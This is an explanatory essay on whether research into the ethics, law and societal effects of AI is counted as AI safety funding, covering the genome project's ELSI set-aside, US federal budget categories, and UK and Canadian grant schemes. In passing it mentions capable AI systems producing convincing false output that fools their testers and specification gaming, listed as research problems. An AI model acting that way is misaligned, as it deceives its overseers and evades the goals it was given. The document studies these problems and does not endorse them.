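# Does research on ethics, law and society count as AI safety funding?

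## What is research on ethical, legal and societal implications, and what is an AI safety total?

Research on the ethical, legal and societal implications (ELSI) of a technology studies how it affects people, how they ought to use it, and which laws should govern it. Governments have paid for such work since around 1990, first in genetics and later in nanotechnology and artificial intelligence. AI safety research began with the worry that AI systems might do severe harm by accident, through misuse, or because people lose control of them. Much of its early funding came from private donors. The two fields overlap most in the study of laws and institutions, so two people adding up "AI safety spending" can reach different totals from the same grants.

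### Where the label came from

The label comes from the Human Genome Project, the international effort that mapped and sequenced human DNA between 1990 and 2003. James Watson, who directed the project at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), told a press conference in October 1988 that part of the project's money would go to studying its effects on society. Dolan, Lee and Cho (2022), in *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*, trace the concern to the memory of eugenics, which had supplied the rationale for mass sterilisation in America and had inspired the Holocaust. The fear was that genetic knowledge could again bring stigma and discrimination on people who carried a disorder.

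Watson's promise became a set-aside, a share of a budget that an agency must keep for one purpose. The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), the part of NIH that ran the project, published the early figures in its *Review of the Ethical, Legal and Social Implications Research Program*. The share was 3 per cent, or $1.5 million, in fiscal year 1990. It rose to 4.7 per cent the next year and averaged 5.1 per cent over fiscal years 1992 to 1995, and the sum had reached $6.3 million by the end of that period. Congress wrote the practice into law in the National Institutes of Health Revitalization Act of June 1993, and the US Code, in GovInfo's copy, still requires the institute's director to make available "not less than 5 percent" for ethical and legal issues. The Department of Energy, NIH's partner in the project, kept its share at 3 per cent. It had planned no set-aside until Senator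 Al Gore pressed one of its officials at a hearing in 1989.

Sources differ on which budget the 5 per cent is a share of. A short history page from NHGRI describes it as 5 per cent of the institute's annual research budget and omits the initial 3 per cent. Benowitz, in *Reflecting On More Than Two Decades Of The Elsi Experiment*, describes it as a share of NIH's genome project budget. ELSIhub's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024) describes it as a share of the extramural budget, which funds researchers outside the institute, and gives the amount for fiscal year 2023 as $23.53 million. If that was exactly 5 per cent, the base was about $470 million. The base matters at least as much as the percentage, because between 1990 and 1995 the money more than quadrupled while the share less than doubled.

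Some people involved in the project thought this share was far too small. Troy Duster, a sociologist who briefly led its ELSI working group in 1996, called a 95 to 5 split between sequencing and social consequences "particularly absurd" and asked why it should not be 50:50. The split remained after he left. In May 2026 the institute proposed renewing its ELSI grant calls with only minor changes (NHGRI, 2026).

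Other funders copied the idea, and the Department of Energy's *Ethical, Legal, and Social Issues* later described the joint effort as a model for ELSI programmes around the world. The European Union adopted a similar label, ELSA, with "aspects" in place of "implications", for its research programme of 1994 to 1998. Norway's research council began a programme called ELSA in 2002, covering nanotechnology, biotechnology and neurotechnology. According to Dolan and colleagues, funders in several countries extended the label to information technology around 2005.

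In *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage and Bryson (2016) made an early attempt to apply the experience of the genome project to AI. They asked US research agencies to fund work on AI's ethical, policy and safety issues in a single recommendation. They also warned that ELSI research in the genome project had a reputation for influencing neither policy nor laboratory work, so they proposed building ethics and policy research into technical projects wherever possible. That approach makes funding hard to count, because one grant then pays for both engineers and ethicists.

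### Three kinds of work, and a fourth

The genome programme's early awards paid for philosophy, social science and governance work out of the same 5 per cent. Wachbroit, at the University of Maryland, examined what medicine assumes about health and normality. Faden, at Johns Hopkins, set out to collect data on how people with genetic conditions fared with privacy and health insurance. Citrin, at the University of Michigan, worked with lay and professional groups on model laws and institutional policies.

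Research on AI divides in the same way. Brundage and Bryson point out that people can become attached to social robots. An ethicist might ask whether a company ought to sell lonely people a companion robot designed to make them fond of it. The ethicist would argue for a position, which others could dispute. A sociologist might instead recruit three hundred owners and a comparison group, then follow them for two years to see whether the owners spend less time with their friends. Either result is possible, and neither would settle whether the company ought to sell the robot.

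Governance research studies which rules would work. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models an AI company that divides its computing power among research into stronger models, research into safety, and paying customers. The starting split is 50, 5 and 45 per cent. A regulator wants more for safety without cutting customers' service too much or delaying progress too long, and has to decide who gives up the computing power. Gan's rule depends on what happens once the push for stronger models ends and that research no longer needs its machines. If customers would then hold more than about 63.5 per cent of the computing power, it is better to take the extra from customers now. Below that level, research into stronger models should give some up too. In the baseline scenario, taking computing power from customers and using it early cuts the chance of catastrophe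 from 75 to 51 per cent. The 51 per cent is not a forecast, because Gan assumes the 75 per cent starting point. Other governance work uses no equations. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), for example, sets out two thresholds for AI systems that do AI research and recommends safeguards at each.

Technical safety research, by contrast, works on the AI system itself. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, a paper by Bengio, Hinton and colleagues published in *Science* in May 2024, lists open problems in this research. A capable system may produce false but convincing output that fools its testers, systems behave unpredictably in situations unlike their training, and researchers understand little of what goes on inside a large model. A rough way to tell technical research from the other kinds is by what a successful project would change. A technical project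 would change a model, or a tool for training or testing one, while a governance project would change a rule or somebody's decision.

The test is rough. Bengio and colleagues list testing models for dangerous capabilities among the technical problems, but they say its purpose is effective governance. Fairness and privacy are even harder to classify. "Privacy and fairness" headed the genome programme's list of priorities, which makes them a clear case of ELSI research. But Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, a statistical survey of publications, put them under *technical* safety, because they meant the computing methods that reduce bias or protect data. They also treated ethics and policy as separate branches of AI safety, so all of this research counts under their definition.

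Labels in grant titles are also an unreliable guide. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) used "ethical AI" to mean the study of ways to avoid harm to humans. It named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a charity whose work most people in the field would now classify as technical safety, as its main funder. Someone who searched for "ethics" and excluded the results from a safety total would miss this work.

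The line between technical and other work also doesn't reflect how important each is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is about scientific priorities, but even it ends with the caveat that scientific progress may not be enough to manage the risks, and may not even be the main bottleneck.

### What goes into a safety total

An AI safety total is a figure for how much a funder, a country or the world has spent on AI safety research in a given period. Whoever compiles one must decide whose money to count, which years and research to include, and whether pledged money counts as spending. Published totals often leave some of these choices unstated.

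The genome programme shows how much a total depends on which funders and which years are counted, even when nobody disputes the subject. Dolan and colleagues report that by the end of fiscal year 1999, NHGRI had spent more than $58 million on ELSI and the Department of Energy $18.2 million. The American total is therefore more than $58 million for NHGRI alone and more than $76 million for both agencies. If two agencies each report the full cost of a study they funded together, adding their figures counts it twice. Benowitz gives the programme's budget as $18 million for fiscal year 2013 and its awards since 1990 as nearly $317 million. Comparing one country's annual figure with another's cumulative total would show a false gap in spending.

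The amount promised can differ just as much from the amount paid. In the United States, Congress appropriates money to an agency, the agency obligates it (commits it to particular projects), and researchers draw it down over the following years. By July 2026, with three-quarters of the fiscal year gone, NIH had obligated only about half of its budget, according to NPR's *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show* (2026). A total based on appropriations would have differed greatly that summer from one based on grants.

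Company pledges are even looser. In 2023 OpenAI promised to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to aligning superintelligent systems, over four years. Gan rightly cites this as a commitment, since the announcement isn't evidence of what the company then used. The computing power would also have to be priced before anyone could add it to a total in dollars. Bengio and colleagues suggest that governments also offer prizes and advance market commitments, where a funder undertakes to buy a product that does not yet exist. If nobody delivers, the funder pays nothing, and a total that included the announcement is permanently too high.

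That leaves the question of what research to include, where the disagreement is about meaning and better bookkeeping will not remove it.

### The call for one-third

People quote safety totals mostly to argue that they are too small. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that only 1 to 3 per cent of AI publications concern safety. They write that major technology companies and public funders should put at least one-third of their AI research and development budgets "towards addressing the above R&D challenges and ensuring AI safety and ethical use".

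The last two words of the sentence suggest that a grant for ethics research counts towards the third, but the sentence's position suggests a narrower reading. It comes straight after a list of technical problems, at the end of a part of the paper headed "Reorient Technical R&D". The proposals on law and regulation come later, under their own heading, and have no budget share attached.

In an earlier version by the same group, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (October 2023), the one-third share was for "ensuring safety and ethical use". The 2024 text ties the money to the list of problems and adds new entries to that list. One is on "inclusive AI development", meaning methods to reduce bias and to bring in the values of the many populations that AI will affect, and another is on assessing risk in its social context.

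The one-third target plainly covers engineering work against bias and tests for dangerous capabilities. It probably leaves out a comparative study of licensing laws. Moral philosophy is unclear, because the phrase "ethical use" would cover it but the heading would not. This can decide whether a funder meets the target. For example, a ministry with an AI research budget of $90 million would need to spend $30 million. If it spends $22 million on technical safety and $9 million on philosophers and ethicists, it meets the target only if the $9 million counts, and otherwise misses by $8 million.

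Few people who repeat the figure check the original wording. Reuters' *Governments, firms should spend more on AI safety, top researchers say* (2023) kept "safety and ethical use". Verdict (2023), a trade publication, reported a third of businesses' *total* research budgets for "AI safety and governance", which changes both the purpose of the money and the budget it comes from. When the *Science* version came out, the journal's publisher, the AAAS, put out a media release, which Scimex carries as *How do we manage the 'extreme risks' posed by advanced AIs?*. The release described the money as being for "assessing and mitigating risks" and left out ethics. The Logic, a Canadian business outlet, had "safety and ethics", and added that Bengio and Hinton had earlier argued for a ratio as high as one to one, the same as Duster's 50:50 in another field a generation before.

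Two funders can classify the same grant differently. Suppose a law faculty wins $900,000 over three years to work out how two governments could check each other's compliance with a cap on the size of AI training runs. Nobody on the team trains models or writes safety code. A foundation that funds work to reduce severe risks from advanced AI would count the full $900,000 as AI safety spending, because it believes that verifiable agreements would help reduce those risks. A research ministry funding the same work would file the grant under ethical, legal and societal research and count none of it as AI safety. If the team also included two computer scientists to build and test the monitoring software, part of the grant would be technical safety research under any definition, but the funder might not have recorded how much.

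## How does the United States government classify this research?

The US government's national plans for AI research put ethical, legal and societal implications (ELSI) under one heading and safety under another. Its budget reports combine both in a single line for AI, so people can look up what ELSI research on AI the government wanted but not how much it spent on that research.

### The national research plans

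The White House has published three national plans for AI research, in 2016, 2019 and 2023. Each has a numbered list of "strategies", which serve as subject headings for the research that federal agencies should fund. In all three plans, Strategy 3 is to understand and address the ethical, legal and societal implications of AI, and Strategy 4 is to ensure the safety and security of AI systems. The latest plan is the *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023), from the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science across federal agencies for the White House. It keeps the eight existing strategies and adds a ninth on international collaboration.

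Engineers work under both Strategy 3 and Strategy 4, although the headings suggest that Strategy 3 is for lawyers and sociologists. Strategy 3, the ELSI strategy, calls for technical work on explainability, or ways to find out why a model produced a particular output, which the council calls a difficult technical problem for deep learning. It also covers metrics for fairness, privacy and bias, and research to stop language models producing harmful or biased text. Some of the methods listed are close to pure mathematics. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer process data without decrypting it, and differential privacy adds random noise to results so that nobody can pick out an individual. Most of the people who do this work are computer scientists. Bengio and colleagues would count some of it, such as the work on explainability, as safety research.

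The ELSI strategy also covers governance research. The council saw an "immediate need" to learn which governance structures would reduce the risks, and it suggested looking to medicine for models. Review boards might steer researchers away from questions that risk harm without clear benefit, and AI might have an equivalent of the trials and monitoring that regulators require for drugs. The law faculty's grant from the previous section would probably fall under the ELSI strategy. It could also fall under the strategy on international collaboration, and the plan has no rule for choosing between them.

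The council also put research on countering malicious uses of AI, such as deepfakes and the manipulation of social media, under ELSI, where a safety funder might not think to look for it. This research appears at the end of Strategy 3, and the council expected it to include both technical and social studies. The same strategy covers the future of work and how AI will change patients' experience of health care. One of its four parts is about using AI to solve social problems, for example by detecting bias in existing practice or making AI tools affordable for poorer hospitals. That work is useful, but it develops applications of AI, and most people would not count it as safety funding.

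The safety strategy is more uniform. The council defines safety as limiting any new harm that an AI system causes, and security as monitoring whether the system is still intact. Most of the research it wants is engineering: testing methods that can keep up with larger systems, mathematical proofs that a program will stay within set limits, and defences against attackers who tamper with training data. The strategy also lists the existential risk associated with artificial general intelligence, and specification gaming, in which an AI system learns to hit its numerical target while avoiding the task the target was meant to measure. Philanthropic safety funders would recognise nearly all of this as safety research.

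Even so, some of Strategy 4 overlaps with Strategy 3. The council lists bias among the "safety and security concerns" that more researchers could address if they had access to large models. It also warns that AI may become so entangled in daily life that it causes societal or environmental problems that are hard or impossible to predict. A project that checks a hiring model for discrimination would fit either strategy.

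Other strategies also contain safety work. Strategy 6 covers standards, benchmarks and methods for auditing AI systems, and Strategy 2 includes the risk that people misuse AI applications. A safety total based on Strategy 4 alone would therefore be too small. Adding all of Strategy 3 would include the missing interpretability and governance research, but also studies of the workplace and AI tools for hospitals.

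### How agencies report the money

The choice would matter more if agencies reported their spending by strategy. Instead, they report it through the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development (NITRD) Program, which coordinates federal computing research and grew out of a 1991 law. NITRD divides the field into categories called program component areas, and each agency must report its spending under them.

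NITRD created a category for AI in fiscal year 2020, after an executive order required agencies to account for AI research in a standard way. It also began to distinguish "core AI" from "AI crosscut". Core AI is research whose primary emphasis is AI, and agencies report it in the AI category. AI crosscut is research that involves AI but has its main emphasis elsewhere. Agencies report it in another category, and NITRD adds it to the AI total separately. For example, research on how attackers could exploit flaws in an AI system's goals is core AI, while most work on robots goes under robotics.

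The National Science and Technology Council's *NITRD and NAIIO Supplement to the President's FY2025 Budget* (2024) gives the last full set of figures from before the change of administration. Agencies requested $3,316.1 million for AI research, 59 per cent of it for core AI. The table breaks down the rest.

| Budget category, fiscal year 2025 request | All research in the category ($ million) | Part that is AI research ($ million) |
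|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence (core AI) | 1,954.5 | 1,954.5 |
| Large-scale data management and analysis | 1,889.5 | 493.0 |
| Human interaction, communication and augmentation | 655.3 | 180.8 |
| Cyber security and privacy | 778.4 | 93.5 |
| Education and workforce | 494.9 | 85.7 |
| The other seven categories | 5,406.8 | 508.6 |
| Total | 11,179.4 | 3,316.1 |

ELSI and safety both fall under core AI, and neither has its own category among the twelve. The council defined core AI in 2024 as covering six subjects: fundamental methods, human-AI collaboration, ELSI, safety and security, datasets and testing environments, and evaluation and standards. The $1,954.5 million is for all six together. That figure probably leaves out some relevant work, since privacy research and broad questions of how people interact with machines each have their own category.

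The federal budget doesn't show how much the government spends on the ELSI of AI or on AI safety. NITRD describes its accounting as aligned with the strategies of the 2019 plan, but its tables divide the money by agency and category, with no figure for any strategy. The 2023 plan's metrics for judging agencies' progress include total investment in AI research and the numbers of scholarships and public datasets, but none covers ELSI or safety. The genome programme's ELSI spending could be counted because the law required the institute to keep that money separate.

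The budget does include some detail, because agencies have to explain any change of more than $10 million and sometimes name a project when they do. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, wanted an extra $30 million for computing infrastructure to "red-team" AI systems, which means attacking them to find their weaknesses. This is safety research on almost any definition. The Department of Energy explained a $28.8 million increase less usefully, listing research on trustworthy AI, privacy technology, AI for computational science and a graduate fellowship without saying how much went to each.

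The AI total seems to leave out part of the funding for one project, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran the project, which built a virtual testbed and other tools for testing the security of machine learning. DARPA gave the project's completion as a reason for cuts in two categories, AI and large-scale data management, but the council's AI table shows no AI money in DARPA's data-management budget. If both entries are right, the project's data-management funding was not counted as AI.

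The National Institutes of Health accounts for well over half of the crosscut. It requested $1,117 million for AI, more than any other agency, and reported only $309.3 million of it as core. The other $807.7 million, its share of the crosscut, is presumably mostly medical research that uses AI as a tool. A study that calculated safety funding as a percentage of "federal AI research" would get a much lower figure if it included this money than if it used core AI alone.

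The supplement includes an inventory that matches programmes to the strategies. A researcher could start from that list but would then have to look up the awards one at a time.

### An earlier line for social research

Before NITRD had a category for AI, it had one called "Social, Economic, and Workforce Implications of IT", which seems to be the kind of category that is missing today. Under it, NITRD's supplement to the 2009 budget lists $98.6 million for 2008 and $112 million requested for 2009 for the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university research outside medicine. The totals for all agencies were $118.7 million and $132.6 million. These figures may not mean that the government spent over $100 million a year on the social side of computing, or that this spending was growing.

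NITRD's *Supplement to the President's FY 2005 Budget* divides its social, economic and workforce category into two parts, education and workforce development and the socioeconomic implications of IT. NSF was the only agency that funded research on the implications. The others used the category for training and teaching. The National Institutes of Health paid for fellowships in medical computing, the Department of Energy for graduate students in computational science, and NASA for classroom software such as a virtual electron microscope.

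If the same division still held in 2008, none of the other agencies' $20.1 million went to social research, so the total for social research was at most NSF's $98.6 million. NSF also funded other work under this heading. Its programmes in 2004 included studies of electronic voting and of how IT affects democracy, as well as efforts to bring more women and minorities into IT careers. NSF attributed the $13 million rise for 2009 to work on bringing "computational thinking" into computing education and into science and engineering. The $11 million it had cut from the budget line the year before was for workforce development.

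Even NSF's research on implications was broader than ELSI. It covered supply chains, electronic business and the productivity of companies that reorganise their work around software. An economist's study of how a manufacturer schedules its machines was in the same category as a political scientist's study of online campaigns.

In fiscal year 2018, according to NITRD's list of changes, it renamed the category "Education and Workforce" and moved social computing to the category for human interaction, communication and augmentation. Two years later, it narrowed the human interaction category to avoid an overlap with the new AI category. No category now has "social" or "economic" in its name. The human interaction category is a poor measure of social research because it also includes work on digital prosthetics and implants, for which the National Institutes of Health wanted another $20.8 million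 in 2025.

The government has never published a separate figure for social research on computing, at least not in these categories. The old category combined it with training, and the current one combines it with machine learning. The US nanotechnology programme, covered in a later section, did have a category for societal research.

### What Congress asked of the AI institutes

Congress grouped the subjects in yet another way in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The Act authorised agencies to fund National AI Research Institutes, which NSF leads and several other agencies help pay for. According to GovInfo's copy of the Act, an institute that focuses on a particular sector, such as health or agriculture, must include a component that addresses the "ethical, societal, safety, and security implications" of using AI in that sector. The institutes received $118.5 million in fiscal year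 2023, and agencies requested $72.3 million for 2025.

An institute on AI in farming must therefore study what could go wrong when farmers use the technology. The clause puts ethics and safety in the same component and doesn't set a share for either. An institute could satisfy it with a group that studied only data ownership and the security of farm machinery, or with one that tested whether a crop-spraying robot could injure people. NITRD's table for the institutes lists one sum per agency per year, so the budget doesn't show what these components cost.

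The duty to have an ethics and safety component does not extend to every institute. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Institutes* gives institutes two ways to qualify, and the duty applies only to the first. The second is to focus on a cross-cutting challenge for AI systems, "including trustworthiness". A trustworthy-AI institute such as TRAILS, whose spending a later section examines, would most naturally qualify the second way. It could hardly study trustworthiness without touching on ethics or safety, but its supporters can't cite that requirement as proof that Congress required it to do safety research.

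In a separate provision on NSF research, also in the U.S. Code (2020), Congress said that AI research may carry "ethical, social, safety, and security risks" that are visible even at the basic stage. It suggested that funders consider these risks when designing and reviewing projects. The provision is a "sense of Congress", which has no legal force. It resembles what Brundage and Bryson proposed in 2016 and makes safety work difficult to count for the same reason. If a computer scientist spends two weeks working out how her software could be abused and then changes the design, she has done some safety work, but her grant report will list all of it as computer science.

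### What has changed since 2025

Within months of taking office, the Trump administration set out to replace the 2023 plan. On 29 April 2025 it opened a month-long consultation. According to NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* (2025), the aim was to rewrite the plan so that the United States would be the "unrivaled world leader in AI". The new version was to cover the next three to five years. The respondents included Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil-society groups, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank. These two disagreed about the direction the plan should take.

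That July the White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) again called for a new research plan, but none seems to have appeared since. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit of all 103 of the Action Plan's recommendations up to 27 August 2026, found that the administration had completed a public output for seven, partly carried out 54 and was still working on nine. The auditors could not verify the other 33 from public sources. The audit mentions no new research plan. The 2023 document is therefore probably still the most recent official description of what ELSI research on AI includes, although the administration that wrote it has left office.

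Federal research priorities changed without a new plan. The Biden administration's first research priority for fiscal year 2025 was trustworthy AI that "protects people's rights and safety". Axios' *AI and quantum lead White House research priorities* (2025) reports that the Trump administration's memo for fiscal year 2027 also put AI at the top, together with quantum computing, and told agency heads that "American dominance is not guaranteed". NSF kept the AI institutes and responded to the Action Plan by promising them new funding, according to AIP (2025), the American Institute of Physics.

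In the spring of 2025, NSF began cancelling existing grants that no longer fitted its priorities, including grants on misinformation and on diversity. Both subjects fall within the ELSI strategy of the 2023 plan, which covers the manipulation of social media and calls for AI that reduces inequity. Because of the cancellations, estimates of ELSI spending based on award announcements may be too high. An announcement gives the full value of a grant, but the researchers may have received only the first year or two of funding.

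The clearest change in classification came in May 2026, when the National Science and Technology Council published its *FY26 NITRD Budget Supplement* (2026). The supplement keeps the AI category but redefines it. The new definition retains five of the six subjects from 2024 in some form and omits ethical, legal and societal implications (ELSI). It also replaces "safety and security" with "security and resilience". The council says it revises its categories partly to reflect "changing Administration priorities", so the rewording was presumably deliberate.

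A new definition does not by itself stop any research. An agency that still has an ELSI grant must report the money somewhere, and the AI category is still the obvious place. Much technical safety research also fits the new wording, since tests for dangerous capabilities can go under evaluation and defences against attack under security. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the government, has published evaluations of the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro and, with the UK's AI Security Institute, a preliminary assessment of the cyber capabilities of another model, Kimi K3. The Wilson Center's audit shows that the Action Plan puts this work under accelerating innovation. Research on ethics or the design of laws no longer has a named place in the budget, and it is harder to say where an official would now enter it.

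The request for AI research also fell, from $3.3 billion for fiscal year 2025 to $2.8 billion for 2026. The request for all computing research fell from $11.2 billion to $7.8 billion, so AI's share rose from about 30 to 36 per cent. Congress can change these requests, and the 2026 request uses the new definition. Comparing the two AI totals does not show whether ethics research lost money, because neither total shows how much was for ethics research.

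## How do the United Kingdom, Canada and the European Union classify it?

The British and Canadian AI safety institutes have both funded social and legal research as AI safety. Britain also funds very similar research through its research councils, which call it "responsible AI". The American research plans, by contrast, generally put research on ethics, law and society under ELSI, separate from AI safety.

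### Responsible AI in Britain

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the public body that includes Britain's research councils, funds Responsible AI UK (RAI UK), a programme led from the University of Southampton. UKRI's call for applicants, *Responsible and trustworthy artificial intelligence*, offered one award of up to £25 million to a team that would connect research across disciplines. In 2023 the government announced £31 million for Southampton in *£54 million boost to develop secure and trustworthy AI research*. The programme runs for four years, according to UKRI's *£12 million for UK projects to address rapid AI advances*, and the money comes from UKRI's Technology Missions Fund and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC). UKRI later added £4 million, and RAI UK now gives the total as £35 million.

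The rise from £25 million to £31 million may be an accounting effect. UKRI offered the £25 million "at 80% full economic cost", which normally means that UKRI pays 80% of a project's cost and the universities pay the rest. £25 million is 80% of £31.25 million, so the announced figure could include the universities' share. But RAI UK describes the whole £35 million as a UKRI investment, and UKRI may have raised the award. The uncertain amount is about £6 million, which is more than the whole first phase of the safety grants described below.

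The programme's purpose is wider than safety, and its leader doesn't share the worry that started the AI safety field. In the University of Glasgow's *UofG lends support to £31m Responsible AI consortium*, the principal investigator says AI "won't threaten humanity". He wants AI to be technically safe, but also wants people to understand how it affects users' wellbeing, their rights and society. Three of the main projects cover health and social care, law enforcement and financial services, and two more cover productivity and how the public can have a say in the design of AI. For its largest projects, UKRI invited researchers from every discipline, including applied ethics. The case studies in RAI UK's *UK RAi Annual Report 2025* (2025) include training for lawyers, a project to help young refugees cope with misinformation, and ways for people affected by AI systems to help audit them for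 harm.

A philanthropic safety funder would probably count little of this as safety research. The auditing work has the best claim to be included, because people must find harms before they can fix them.

### The AI Security Institute's first grants

The British government announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The institute's first grant scheme was largely about society, although *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) describes the institute and its American and Japanese counterparts as technical bodies whose central task is to test advanced models.

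The UK AI Safety Institute opened a grant scheme for systemic AI safety in October 2024. Its *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* gives the reason for the scheme, which is that the risks from AI depend on the systems and infrastructure around a model as well as on the model. The UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely* lists the scheme's aims as making society more resilient to deepfakes, misinformation and cyber-attacks, and raising public trust. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* gives the budget as £4 million at first, rising to £8.5 million.

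The UK AI Security Institute told applicants that it would not fund work on the models themselves. Its *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* illustrates the rule with misinformation. Fine-tuning a model (training it further) to make fewer false statements was out of scope, but helping people trust genuine news and pictures, even if AI output remained unreliable, was in scope. Suitable topics also included insurance markets for AI risk, worker retraining and the education of judges. So a British scheme with "AI safety" in its name excluded much of the work covered by a narrow definition of AI safety and funded much that falls outside it.

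More than 300 teams applied, and 20 received seed grants of up to £200,000 each. The winners appear in the UK AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*. Going by their titles, at least five are mainly social or governance research:

- The Alan Turing Institute is studying how AI-made disinformation during a security incident could lead to public disorder.
- Carl Macrae, at Nottingham, is designing a process for investigating AI incidents and learning from them.
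- Gina Neff, at Queen Mary University of London, is studying how workplaces can counter systemic risks.
- A team from Cambridge and Anglia Ruskin is working on the ethical use of AI by public-sector staff.
- King's College London and two robotics companies are studying the skills that people need to work safely with AI-controlled machines.

Other projects are plainly engineering. One team at Oxford is working on how to test and certify AI agents that operate a computer, and one at Imperial College London is building a way to run models without exposing the data. Another Oxford project pairs Nick Hawes, a roboticist, with Ruth Chang, a philosopher who argues that two options can be comparable even when neither is better and they are not equally good. The institute describes the project as improving how AI systems make decisions. This uses philosophy to change a model, and it's hard to see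 how it fits a scheme that excluded work on models.

If the five social projects each received the maximum, they cost £1 million, a quarter of the first phase's funding. EPSRC helped run the selection, so it was funding "responsible AI" at Southampton while assessing "AI safety" bids on some of the same topics.

### What the change of name removed

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". In it, Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start.

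The two men were mostly right about the testing of models but less so about the grants. The institute's examples for applicants to the systemic safety scheme had included AI that reinforces social biases in the emergency services, and biased transport systems that affect city planning and access to services. Bias was therefore a small part of the scheme until the new remit removed it.

After February 2025, social scientists could still win funding from the UK AI Security Institute, provided they did not study discrimination or free speech. The 20 winners it announced under its new name included the studies of workplaces and public disorder. In March 2025 it opened a Challenge Fund with grants of £50,000 to £200,000, and listed disruption to financial markets, healthcare and energy grids among the fund's concerns, along with cyber-attacks and misuse.

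The government continued research on bias outside the institute. In a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) explained that other parts of his department were dealing with it. He named the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which funds ways to reduce discrimination by AI, and the department's work on AI assurance, which he said helps the economy adopt AI "safely and responsibly". Counting only the institute's budget would therefore show bias research disappearing in 2025, while counting the whole department's budget might show no change.

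Critics thought the change was more than a division of labour. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes one of them, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society. In October 2024, before the name change, Araujo and colleagues had already recorded the criticism that safety institutes might neglect fairness and bias.

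The department that Kyle described no longer exists in that form, because the UK government announced in July 2026 that it would divide up the department's functions (*Machinery of Government changes*). The AI Security Institute moves to the Cabinet Office, and support for research goes to a new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. UKRI will presumably move with the research, which would put British "responsible AI" and "AI safety" under different ministries.

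### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute's largest grant scheme, the Alignment Project, is much closer to what philanthropic funders mean by technical safety. The institute's *Our priority research areas* sets two aims: to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and to design systems that don't attempt them. The institute launched the project in July 2025 with over £15 million, and the fund had grown to £27 million by February 2026. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, also from the institute, announced the first 60 grants, from more than 800 applications.

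That works out at about £450,000 a project, more than twice the maximum for a systemic safety grant. The average is rough. In February, the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* described the £27 million as available for research and said a second round was expected that summer. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* later described the same sum as already awarded and said a similar programme was unlikely in 2026.

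Much of the £27 million comes from outside the British public sector. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, and the other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Schmidt Sciences, the Australian government and CIFAR, the Canadian research body described below. UKRI is also a backer, so it funds research as "alignment" in one programme and "responsible AI" in another. We therefore can't tell how the government will label a project just from knowing that UKRI paid for it.

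Even this technical fund includes some work on institutions. Dirk Bergemann of Yale, Stephen Morris of MIT and their colleagues are applying mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies which rules lead self-interested parties to a desired result. Part of the project models how an AI system adapts to a user's preferences over time, and what happens if its designers make it forget some of what it has learned. Another part, which a strict reader would call governance research, designs institutions and "rules of the game" around AI systems in use, to help policymakers as well as developers.

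### Canada's broader definition

Canada launched its AI Safety Institute in November 2024 with 50 million Canadian dollars (C$). The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), an independent organisation with government and private backers, runs one of the institute's research programmes with a federal contribution of C$27 million. CIFAR said from the outset that the institute would address "societal, technical and ethical challenges". *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers* (Lowey, 2025) reports that the programme's directors would start with known and emerging risks rather than the long-term risk to humanity's survival, and would not fund research on AI's environmental impact.

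CIFAR's first ten AI safety Catalyst Grants, of C$100,000 each, went mostly to engineering projects. *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program* (Brooks, 2025) lists automated searches for weaknesses in language models, methods to stop image models from memorising private data, and a "black box" recorder for autonomous chemistry laboratories. One project draws on economics and political science, but applies them to groups of AI agents that debate what is right.

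CIFAR's later call, *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), defined AI safety as having "both technical and sociotechnical dimensions" and required the lead researcher to have expertise in the social sciences or humanities. Applicants could study what lessons nuclear governance offers for AI, what it means to align AI with human values in different cultures, or how people have talked about safety in the past. The call emphasised the most advanced models, so it was narrower than a general fund for research on technology and society. Each project could receive up to C$70,000 a year for two years.

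CIFAR chose eight projects, which Davidson (2026) describes in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*. They divide roughly as follows.

| Kind of work | What the projects do |
|---|---|
| Governance | Build a model for Indigenous communities to oversee AI; work out how to certify AI for professional roles, for example in health care and finance |
| Experiments on people | Test whether repeated chats with an AI change voters' attitudes; whether simulated empathy damages medical judgement; whether safeguards can remove biased persuasion from public consultations; whether AI can correct factual mistakes among English and French speakers |
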